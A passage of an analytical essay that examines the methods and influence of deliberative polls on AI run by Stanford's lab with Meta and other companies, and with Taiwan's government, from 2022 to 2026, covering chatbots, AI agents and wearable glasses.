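Both Broxmeyer and Chang and colleagues emphasize that participants became more positive about AI. The share who thought AI has a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States, from 56.4% to 61.0% in Germany, from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain and from 77.6% to 81.7% in Brazil. But Chang and colleagues do not compare these changes with the control group's, so the figures cannot show that deliberation caused them. Spain's 8.8-point rise may well be too large to be ordinary drift, but drift could much more easily explain the other three, all under 5 points. The comparison should be possible, because the control group took the same surveys. For example, Kim, Dale and Tsoir's *Rebuilding Trust?* uses difference-in-differences to estimate the forum's effect on trust in other people and in the sponsor.

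In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) use the forum's American results as a benchmark for how chatbots influence opinion. They reason that deliberation is a legitimate way to change people's minds, so a chatbot's influence is less worrying if it moves opinion in the same direction. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to discuss either a policy topic or travel with one of six language models. On the forum's questions, policy chats tended to shift opinion in the same direction as the forum had, while travel chats did not, so ordinary drift is unlikely to explain the match. However, across the four deliberative polls in the study, deliberation had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, and the chats did not. The benchmark is also imprecise because so few of the American shifts stand out from the control group's, so a small disagreement with it would be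 weak evidence against a model.

### Who turned up

Chang and colleagues describe the participants as highly representative and conclude that the results generalise to each country's population. That is a much stronger claim than saying the event changed participants' minds. Whether it holds depends on who joined a YouGov panel, who was interested in the forum, and who then spent a weekend attending it.

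About a third of the people YouGov interviewed were interested, and 39% of those invited to deliberate completed the process. If YouGov had invited everyone who was interested, about 13 of every 100 people interviewed would have finished. People who finished probably differed from the rest in other ways besides having more free time. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, which seems high for the general public less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

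YouGov weighted the results by age, gender and education, and in the United States also by race. If women over 55 make up 10% of a sample but 20% of the population, weighting counts each of them twice. This corrects the balance between groups, but not for differences between people in the same group who attended and those who did not. If the women over 55 who attended were more curious about AI than those who did not, counting each attendee twice increases the effect of that bias on the results.

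The comparison with the control group also can't show whether participants resembled the two-thirds of people who were not interested, because the controls had volunteered too. It can only show whether participants resembled other volunteers.

Dropout also weakens the comparison between the groups. Random assignment made them similar at the start, but 74% of the controls completed the study, compared with 39% of those invited to deliberate. Those who spent a weekend deliberating may therefore differ from those who only filled in questionnaires, as in the climate poll.

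In Brazil, Spain and the United States, participants and controls began with similar opinions on nearly everything. In Germany, they initially differed significantly on 13 of the 36 items, where about two would be expected by chance. The largest gap was on letting informed users use chatbots in any way, including for romance, which participants rated 3.77 and controls 4.83. The participants' rating then rose to 4.31 while the controls' fell to 4.76, a significant estimated effect of 0.60. Participants were still less favourable than the controls, who had not deliberated.

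Difference-in-differences allows two groups to start at different levels, but it assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the event. That is doubtful for groups that started a point apart. Five of Germany's eight significant effects are on items where the groups' starting opinions differed significantly. In all five, the gap between the groups shrank, and in two, the group that started lower finished higher. A gap that is partly due to chance in the first survey tends to shrink in the second, and the method counts that shrinkage as an effect. The Brazilian result on past conversations does not have this problem, because participants began 0.67 points below the controls and moved further away.

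These problems would have to bias the results very heavily to overturn the finding that most Americans would let chatbots use past conversations if people are informed and can delete them, since 78% of American participants agreed. A smaller majority, 54.4%, thought AI has a positive impact. Even a simple random sample of 393 people, the size of the American group, would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, which is too large for this figure to establish a national majority.

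### Did people change places?

An average can stay the same while many individuals change their minds in opposite directions. Goyal and colleagues measured this kind of movement, which they call opinion mixing, in both the 2022 and 2023 forums. They used Kendall's tau, a statistic that compares the order of people's ratings before and after the event. For every possible pair of people, it checks whether the one who gave the higher rating in the first survey also did so in the second:

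τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs.

Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8, and after deliberation they rate it 5, 2 and 8. The average and the spread are unchanged, but the first two people have swapped places. Two of the three pairs keep their order and one reverses, so τ = (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. If everyone had moved up by one point, τ would be 1, and it falls as more pairs reverse.

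People give slightly different answers whenever a survey is repeated, so the control group is essential here too. Tau was lower among participants than among controls on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 (97%) and on 41 of 44 in 2023 (93%). The median tau was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for controls in 2022, and 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for controls in 2023.

The effect is consistent but small. In the control group, a tau of 0.385 means that about 31 of every 100 pairs reversed their order. Among participants, a tau of 0.327 means that about 34 did. Most of the reordering came from asking people twice, and deliberation added about three pairs in 100. The high percentages of questions showing this effect are also weaker evidence than they look, because the same people answered every question, so the results are not independent.

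Goyal and colleagues interpret the extra mixing as a sign that people reconsidered their positions. But their calculation pools all the countries, so some of the mixing could come from changes in how the countries rank against one another. On whether chatbots should be humanlike, Spain's average began below Germany's and ended above it. That would reverse the order of many Spanish-German pairs of participants even if the order within each country stayed the same. Calculating tau separately for each country would show how much these shifts between countries contribute.

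Deliberation did not consistently bring people closer together. In 2022, disagreement, measured by the variance of the ratings, increased on 28 of the 71 questions among participants but on only two among controls. In 2023, it increased on four of 44 questions among participants, and the typical fall in disagreement was somewhat larger than in the control group.

To look for the causes of opinion change, Goyal and colleagues used another deliberative poll on the platform, Shaping Our Future, held in 2021 with 38 American colleges and universities. Unlike the Meta forums, it let them match what people said about each proposal with survey questions on the same proposal. GPT-4 rated 6,232 statements from 1 to 5 for novelty and for justification, meaning the use of examples or anecdotes. GPT-4o scored each statement 0 if it opposed the proposal, 1 if it was neutral and 2 if it supported the proposal.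 The researchers averaged these scores for each proposal in each room and compared them with the change in the room's average opinion.

In rooms with average justification, one extra point of expressed support was associated with a 1.60-point larger shift toward the proposal. In rooms where justification was one point higher, it was associated with a shift about 2.07 points larger (1.60 + 0.47). Novelty made no significant difference. A familiar argument with a good example may therefore persuade people more than a new argument without one.

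Goyal and colleagues state that these links cannot be interpreted causally. Participants completed the first survey before they received the briefing, so some may have spoken in favour of a proposal because reading the briefing had already changed their minds. The researchers partly addressed this by looking only at participants who said nothing about a given proposal, and so could not have been reporting their own change of mind. They found a similar pattern. But the rooms may have differed in other ways, such as how attentive or friendly people were, and the event had no control group. The analysis also treats 460 combinations of room and proposal as independent, although each room supplied three or five of them, so the result for justification (p = 0.021) is probably less certain than it appears.

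A randomised trial could test the idea. The platform already nudges quiet participants to speak, and in half the rooms, chosen at random, organisers could have the nudge also ask for a supporting example. If opinions in those rooms followed the balance of the arguments more closely than in the others, the examples would probably be the cause.

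## Forums on AI agents and wearables, 2024 to 2026, and what sponsors did with the results

Between October 2024 and November 2025, Stanford's lab ran three more forums on the platform with technology companies. Two were about AI agents, software that carries out tasks for users, such as booking a trip. The other was about AI glasses and other wearables.

### Agents that remember and act

In October 2024, 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed 19 proposals for Meta about how AI agents should personalise their service and interact with users. Chang and colleagues treat the event as five independent polls because each country had its own sample. Another 1,033 people took the surveys as a control group.

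Most participants supported letting agents remember their past behaviour, and support was higher if users could choose what the agent remembers. Tsoi's *Comparing African Voices on AI* reports that, after deliberating, 82.8% of Nigerian participants and 58.1% of South African participants supported memory by default, and 90.9% of Nigerian participants supported letting users choose. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* describes this as support for memory "as long as transparency and user controls are in place". Many participants preferred these controls but did not require them, since majorities in both countries also accepted memory by default.

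Participants also wanted an agent to ask clarifying questions before producing anything, and to tell users when it is responding to emotional cues. These findings come from *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary by CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab. People were more willing to let an agent help with a user's relationships if the other person knew about it. Yadav's *Public Attitudes Toward AI in Saudi Arabia* reports that support there for letting an agent help without the other person's knowledge fell during the event.

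The share of participants who saw AI as having a positive impact on their lives rose from 77.2% to 88.7% in Nigeria, but only from 62.7% to 63.8% in South Africa. CDDRL reports that participants and the control group had similar attitudes at the start, but it does not report how the control group's attitudes changed, so some of Nigeria's rise may have happened without the deliberation.

The Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025 involved six companies (Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal) and 503 participants from India and the United States. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to the riskier tasks if the agent protected their privacy or needed the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to adapt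 to local culture by asking users about their norms. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they preferred this to agents guessing from location or language.

The lab's announcement contains no percentages and does not mention a control group. It lists Siu as the contact for a full briefing. A company deciding whether an agent may send a payment would need to know whether 55% or 85% of people wanted to approve it first. It would also need to know how many approval requests people will tolerate, since participants in the 2023 forum turned against a reminder with every response.

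Siu has announced a second Industry-Wide Forum for 2026, with more companies and a broader agenda. It is unclear whether it has taken place.

### Who controls the glasses

Meta's forum on wearables, also in November 2025, is much better documented. The lab published separate reports on the United States and India in June 2026. It counted 319 American and 261 Indian participants, slightly more than Meta's figures of 300 and 250. Before the event, participants could question a chatbot that drew only on the briefing materials, and 56.5% of the Americans and 85.2% of the Indians did.

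The table shows the percentage in favour before and after deliberation.

| Proposal | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses always process the surroundings and decide alone when to capture | 18 → 16 | 53 → 39 |
| Glasses decide what to capture but ask permission first | 41 → 46 | 70 → 76 |
| The wearer controls processing, and glasses capture only on command | 73 → 86 | 81 → 81 |
| In public, people decide for themselves, following social norms | 59 → 68 | 73 → 71 |
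| In public, governments decide | 32 → 39 | 65 → 74 |
| In public, companies decide | 23 → 24 | 58 → 53 |
| In public, the AI assistant decides | 22 → 20 | 62 → 50 |
| In public, no rules | 36 → 24 | 42 → 37 |
| At work or school, the workplace or school decides | 63 → 80 | 75 → 80 |

In both countries, the most popular capture proposal was the one that left the wearer in control. American support for always-on capture barely changed, but opposition rose from 55% to 73% as people who had been undecided or neutral came to oppose it. The Indian report gives final support for always-on capture as 29.4% in its text and 39.4% in its table. The table's figure is correct, because the answers there add up to 100%.

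Part of the apparent disagreement between India and the United States about government may come from how people use the rating scale. Participants rated each proposal separately, so they could support several. In India, 81% wanted glasses that capture only on command and 39% wanted glasses that decide on their own when to capture. These total 120%, so at least 20% supported both contradictory proposals. In the United States, that overlap could be as small as 2%. At least 11% of Indian participants also wanted both government decisions about public use and no rules. Some of them probably tended to agree with whatever statement they read, which would inflate support for government, companies and the AI assistant alike. The ranking of proposals within India is therefore more reliable than the comparison with the United States.

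That tendency may also explain why 50.9% of the Indian participants agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, compared with 20% of the Americans. According to both reports, the platform nudged people to speak, but its developers, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, say a software fault kept the nudges off participants' screens at the time, so they are an unlikely cause. Participants may have been reacting to the recorded introductions or the on-screen arguments.

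In the Indian sample, 63% of participants were urban and about 45% were graduates, though most Indians live in rural areas and few have degrees. The lab nonetheless calls the sample representative of the general population. The Indian participants may also have understood the topic poorly, since only 33.4% could identify the correct description of an AI wearable after the event, slightly fewer than before. Among American participants, the share rose from 46.1% to 60.3%.

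Both reports state that a control group took both surveys, but they compare participants with the control group only at the start, when the two groups differed significantly on two proposals in the United States and none in India. The changes in the table therefore don't subtract any change in the control group. Chang and colleagues published the full comparison for the 2023 forum, and most of the American changes could not be distinguished from the control group's. The same adjustment here could considerably shrink the 13.1-point fall in Indian support for always-on capture, or leave it unchanged.

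### What Meta did with the answers

Meta promises to publish updates on how each forum influences its decisions. The table lists what Meta has published and includes the two earlier forums for comparison.

| Forum | Follow-up that Meta or its partners announced | Change attributed to the results | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaverse, 2022 | Use in product and policy decisions | Mute assist, a speech-detection tool for public virtual worlds | That the tool exists |
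| Chatbots, 2023 | Another forum in more countries | User notifications, the approach to chatbot memory, a more neutral default | Whether products have these features |
| Agents, 2024 | More disclosure, calls with participants, support for outside research | None named | Whether Meta publishes updates and outsiders publish research |
| Industry-wide, 2025 | A larger forum in 2026 | None named | Whether the next forum happens |
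| Wearables, 2025 | Briefings for product teams | None named | Nothing, since the briefings are internal |

Meta has kept some of its promises about the process. Broxmeyer said in April 2024 that Meta would hold another forum in additional countries, and it did so that October. The lab announced in *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* that Meta would support independent researchers who wanted to evaluate the data. Outside researchers have since analysed forum data, as Hewitt and colleagues did for their chatbot benchmark.

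The link between results and products is much harder to establish. Meta gives its most detailed account in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, where it credits the forum with helping to shape some of its "most foundational choices" about generative AI. It cites an overwhelming consensus that chatbots should use past conversations if users know about it. Most participants did hold that view, but most had held it before deliberating, so an ordinary survey would have given Meta the same answer. A company that wanted to build a personalised assistant would also have had reason to add memory without a forum.

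Meta also says the forum helped its designers choose a more neutral default for AI agents. But majorities in all four countries supported, after deliberating, making chatbots as humanlike as possible if users are informed. The neutral default may be a sensible way to protect vulnerable users, whom participants also mentioned, but Meta could have cited the same forum to support a humanlike default.

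Meta could make its claims testable by publishing its intended design before a forum and explaining afterwards what it changed and why, but it has not done this for any of the five forums. For the Industry-Wide Forum, Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the participants' views underscored the importance of Cohere's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards. Her statement suggests that Cohere agreed with the public, but not that the public influenced its decisions.

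In September 2025, nearly two years after the chatbot forum, *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) cited news reports about Meta's internal AI guidelines as a reminder that small groups often write such rules behind closed doors. Siu still presents the forums as a promising start, but her example suggests that the 2023 forum, whatever else it influenced, had not opened up the way Meta writes rules for its chatbots.

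### The case against company sponsorship

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines the purpose, design and outcomes of the deliberations that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned. All three matter because a sponsor can shape the result without interfering in any discussion.

The sponsor's influence begins with the agenda. Canning Malkin told Democracy Technologies, an online magazine that observed the 2023 forum, that governments also limit what a deliberation can achieve before anyone selects the participants, and that private sponsors complicate the problem. Meta's generative AI and governance teams set that forum's topics with Stanford. Meta looks for topics that are significant, difficult and broad, where "broad" means affecting a whole area of governance, "not just a single product". This is a reasonable way to get lasting advice, but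 it excludes the most awkward questions, such as whether Meta should withdraw a particular feature. It also makes the forum's influence on Meta's products harder to trace, because broad principles are compatible with many products.

All three proposals about what AI glasses should capture concerned the wearer's control, and none covered whether bystanders should have to agree to being recorded, although participants raised the issue themselves. Meta can truthfully report that people want user control, but the survey did not measure how many would put a bystander's privacy above the wearer's wishes.

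Attitudes to AI differ so much between countries that the choice of countries can affect a forum's main finding. Before deliberating, 63% to 77% of participants in each country in the 2024 forum thought AI had a positive impact on their lives. In the United States, the figure was 50% in 2023 and 38% in 2025. Meta concluded from the 2024 forum that the public "in these regions" supports a vision of personalised AI. That qualification is essential, because a forum in Germany and the United States might have produced a less favourable result. The lab said it selected the countries to give people in the Global South a say, which is a good reason, and nothing suggests that Meta picked them for their optimism.

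The most serious objection is that sponsors don't have to act on the results. Democracy Technologies reports that Meta had not committed beforehand to any specific follow-up in 2023, and that some participants were unsure why Meta was consulting them. Governments often promise only to consider a deliberation's recommendations, but voters can punish them for ignoring those recommendations. Kris Rose, then Meta's head of governance insights, called the concern about commitment "a fair question". Meta has accepted outside constraints elsewhere, pledging to follow certain rulings of its Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions, unless doing so would break the law. Promising to answer each forum result publicly within six months, with reasons for any refusal, would constrain Meta far less.

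The organisers point to outside vetting as one safeguard. For the Industry-Wide Forum, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Collective Intelligence Project and academics from two Indian institutions checked the briefing materials, and some of them served as expert panelists. Reviewers can catch a slanted argument, but they have little power over what is missing from an agenda if they receive it finished. The Collective Intelligence Project was also not a complete outsider, as it had joined the forum as a partner, according to its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*.

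Publication is a stronger safeguard, because it lets others find errors and challenge a sponsor's summary. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables*, for example, emphasises that Americans favoured "individual agency" in public. The full report also shows that 64.5% of them opposed having no rules for public use. This safeguard depends on the quality of the published data, though, and the lab has released less of the control-group evidence since 2023.

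Involving several companies in a forum makes it harder for any of them to tailor the questions to its own product, but it doesn't remove the interests they share. All six companies in the Industry-Wide Forum had reasons to want the public to accept agents, and none had an obvious reason to ask whether companies should delay releasing them. Siu concedes that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and calls on policymakers to create institutional frameworks that encourage public deliberation.

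### When the question comes from government

Taiwan's government used the platform on 23 March 2024 to ask how large online platforms should use AI to protect the integrity of information. The Ministry of Digital Affairs commissioned National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University to run the assembly with Stanford's lab. It sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers, received 1,760 valid replies and selected people by gender, age and region. For an afternoon, 447 people met in 44 rooms, 12 of which were made up of people who worked in digital jobs.

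Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reported the results in *“Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity” Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*. Support for most regulations began high and fell slightly. The share who wanted the government to suspend AI systems that violate integrity standards, pending a review, fell from 90.4% to 83.5%. Support for forcing platforms to disclose their algorithms changed the most, falling from 83.1% to 55.6%. The ministry mentions no control group, but drift in opinion over a short period is unlikely to explain a fall of 27.5 points.

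Of the participants, 85.3% agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity, and 86.2% agreed that government should. At least 71% therefore assigned primary responsibility to both. This gave the ministry broad support for action but little help in choosing between self-regulation and government oversight. The sample was also unusually well educated, with 88% having a college or graduate degree.

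On 17 April, Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, presented the results to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang asked them to respond to three demands: label AI content and cite sources, temporarily suspend accounts that persistently post deceptive content, and mark generated images and videos with signatures or watermarks. Meta's representative agreed that labelling was important but said AI-generated content is not necessarily harmful.

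The legislature amended the digital signatures law in May and passed an anti-fraud act in July, and Tang presents both as results of the deliberation. The anti-fraud act gave the government power over fraudulent online advertisements. It binds Meta, which was free to ignore the advice of its own forums, and Tang says the government fined Facebook nearly NT$20 million for violations.

The assembly probably did more to help these laws pass than to determine their content. Four days after the assembly, Tang said that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs would soon regulate advertising platforms and require advertisers to use digital signatures, according to the ministry's transcript *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students*. The ministry is unlikely to have developed that plan in four days, and the survey results it published include no question about fraudulent advertisements. Still, no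 party had a majority in the legislature, and evidence of broad public support may well have made agreement easier. Outsiders can examine the assembly's influence because the ministry publishes transcripts and the laws are public, but they have no comparable record of Meta's product decisions.

In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a poll on the proposals in Colorado's AI act, which regulates software that makes or informs decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and healthcare. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. It names no legislature or agency that requested the poll or agreed to respond to it, so lawmakers were free to decide how much weight to give the results.

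The poll was well timed because Colorado was still revising the act. Lawmakers passed it in 2024 but, as GovTech reports, delayed enforcement until 30 June 2026, and a state working group drew up a framework for changing it. State senator Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the original act, said his priority was for consumers to know about a decision and have a chance to correct it (Birkeland, 2026, *AI policy group makes recommendations*). The poll covered consumer rights, so it could have shown how Coloradans weigh these protections against their cost to businesses. But even a simple random sample of 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so support among the Colorado participants would need to reach about 64% to establish a statewide majority.
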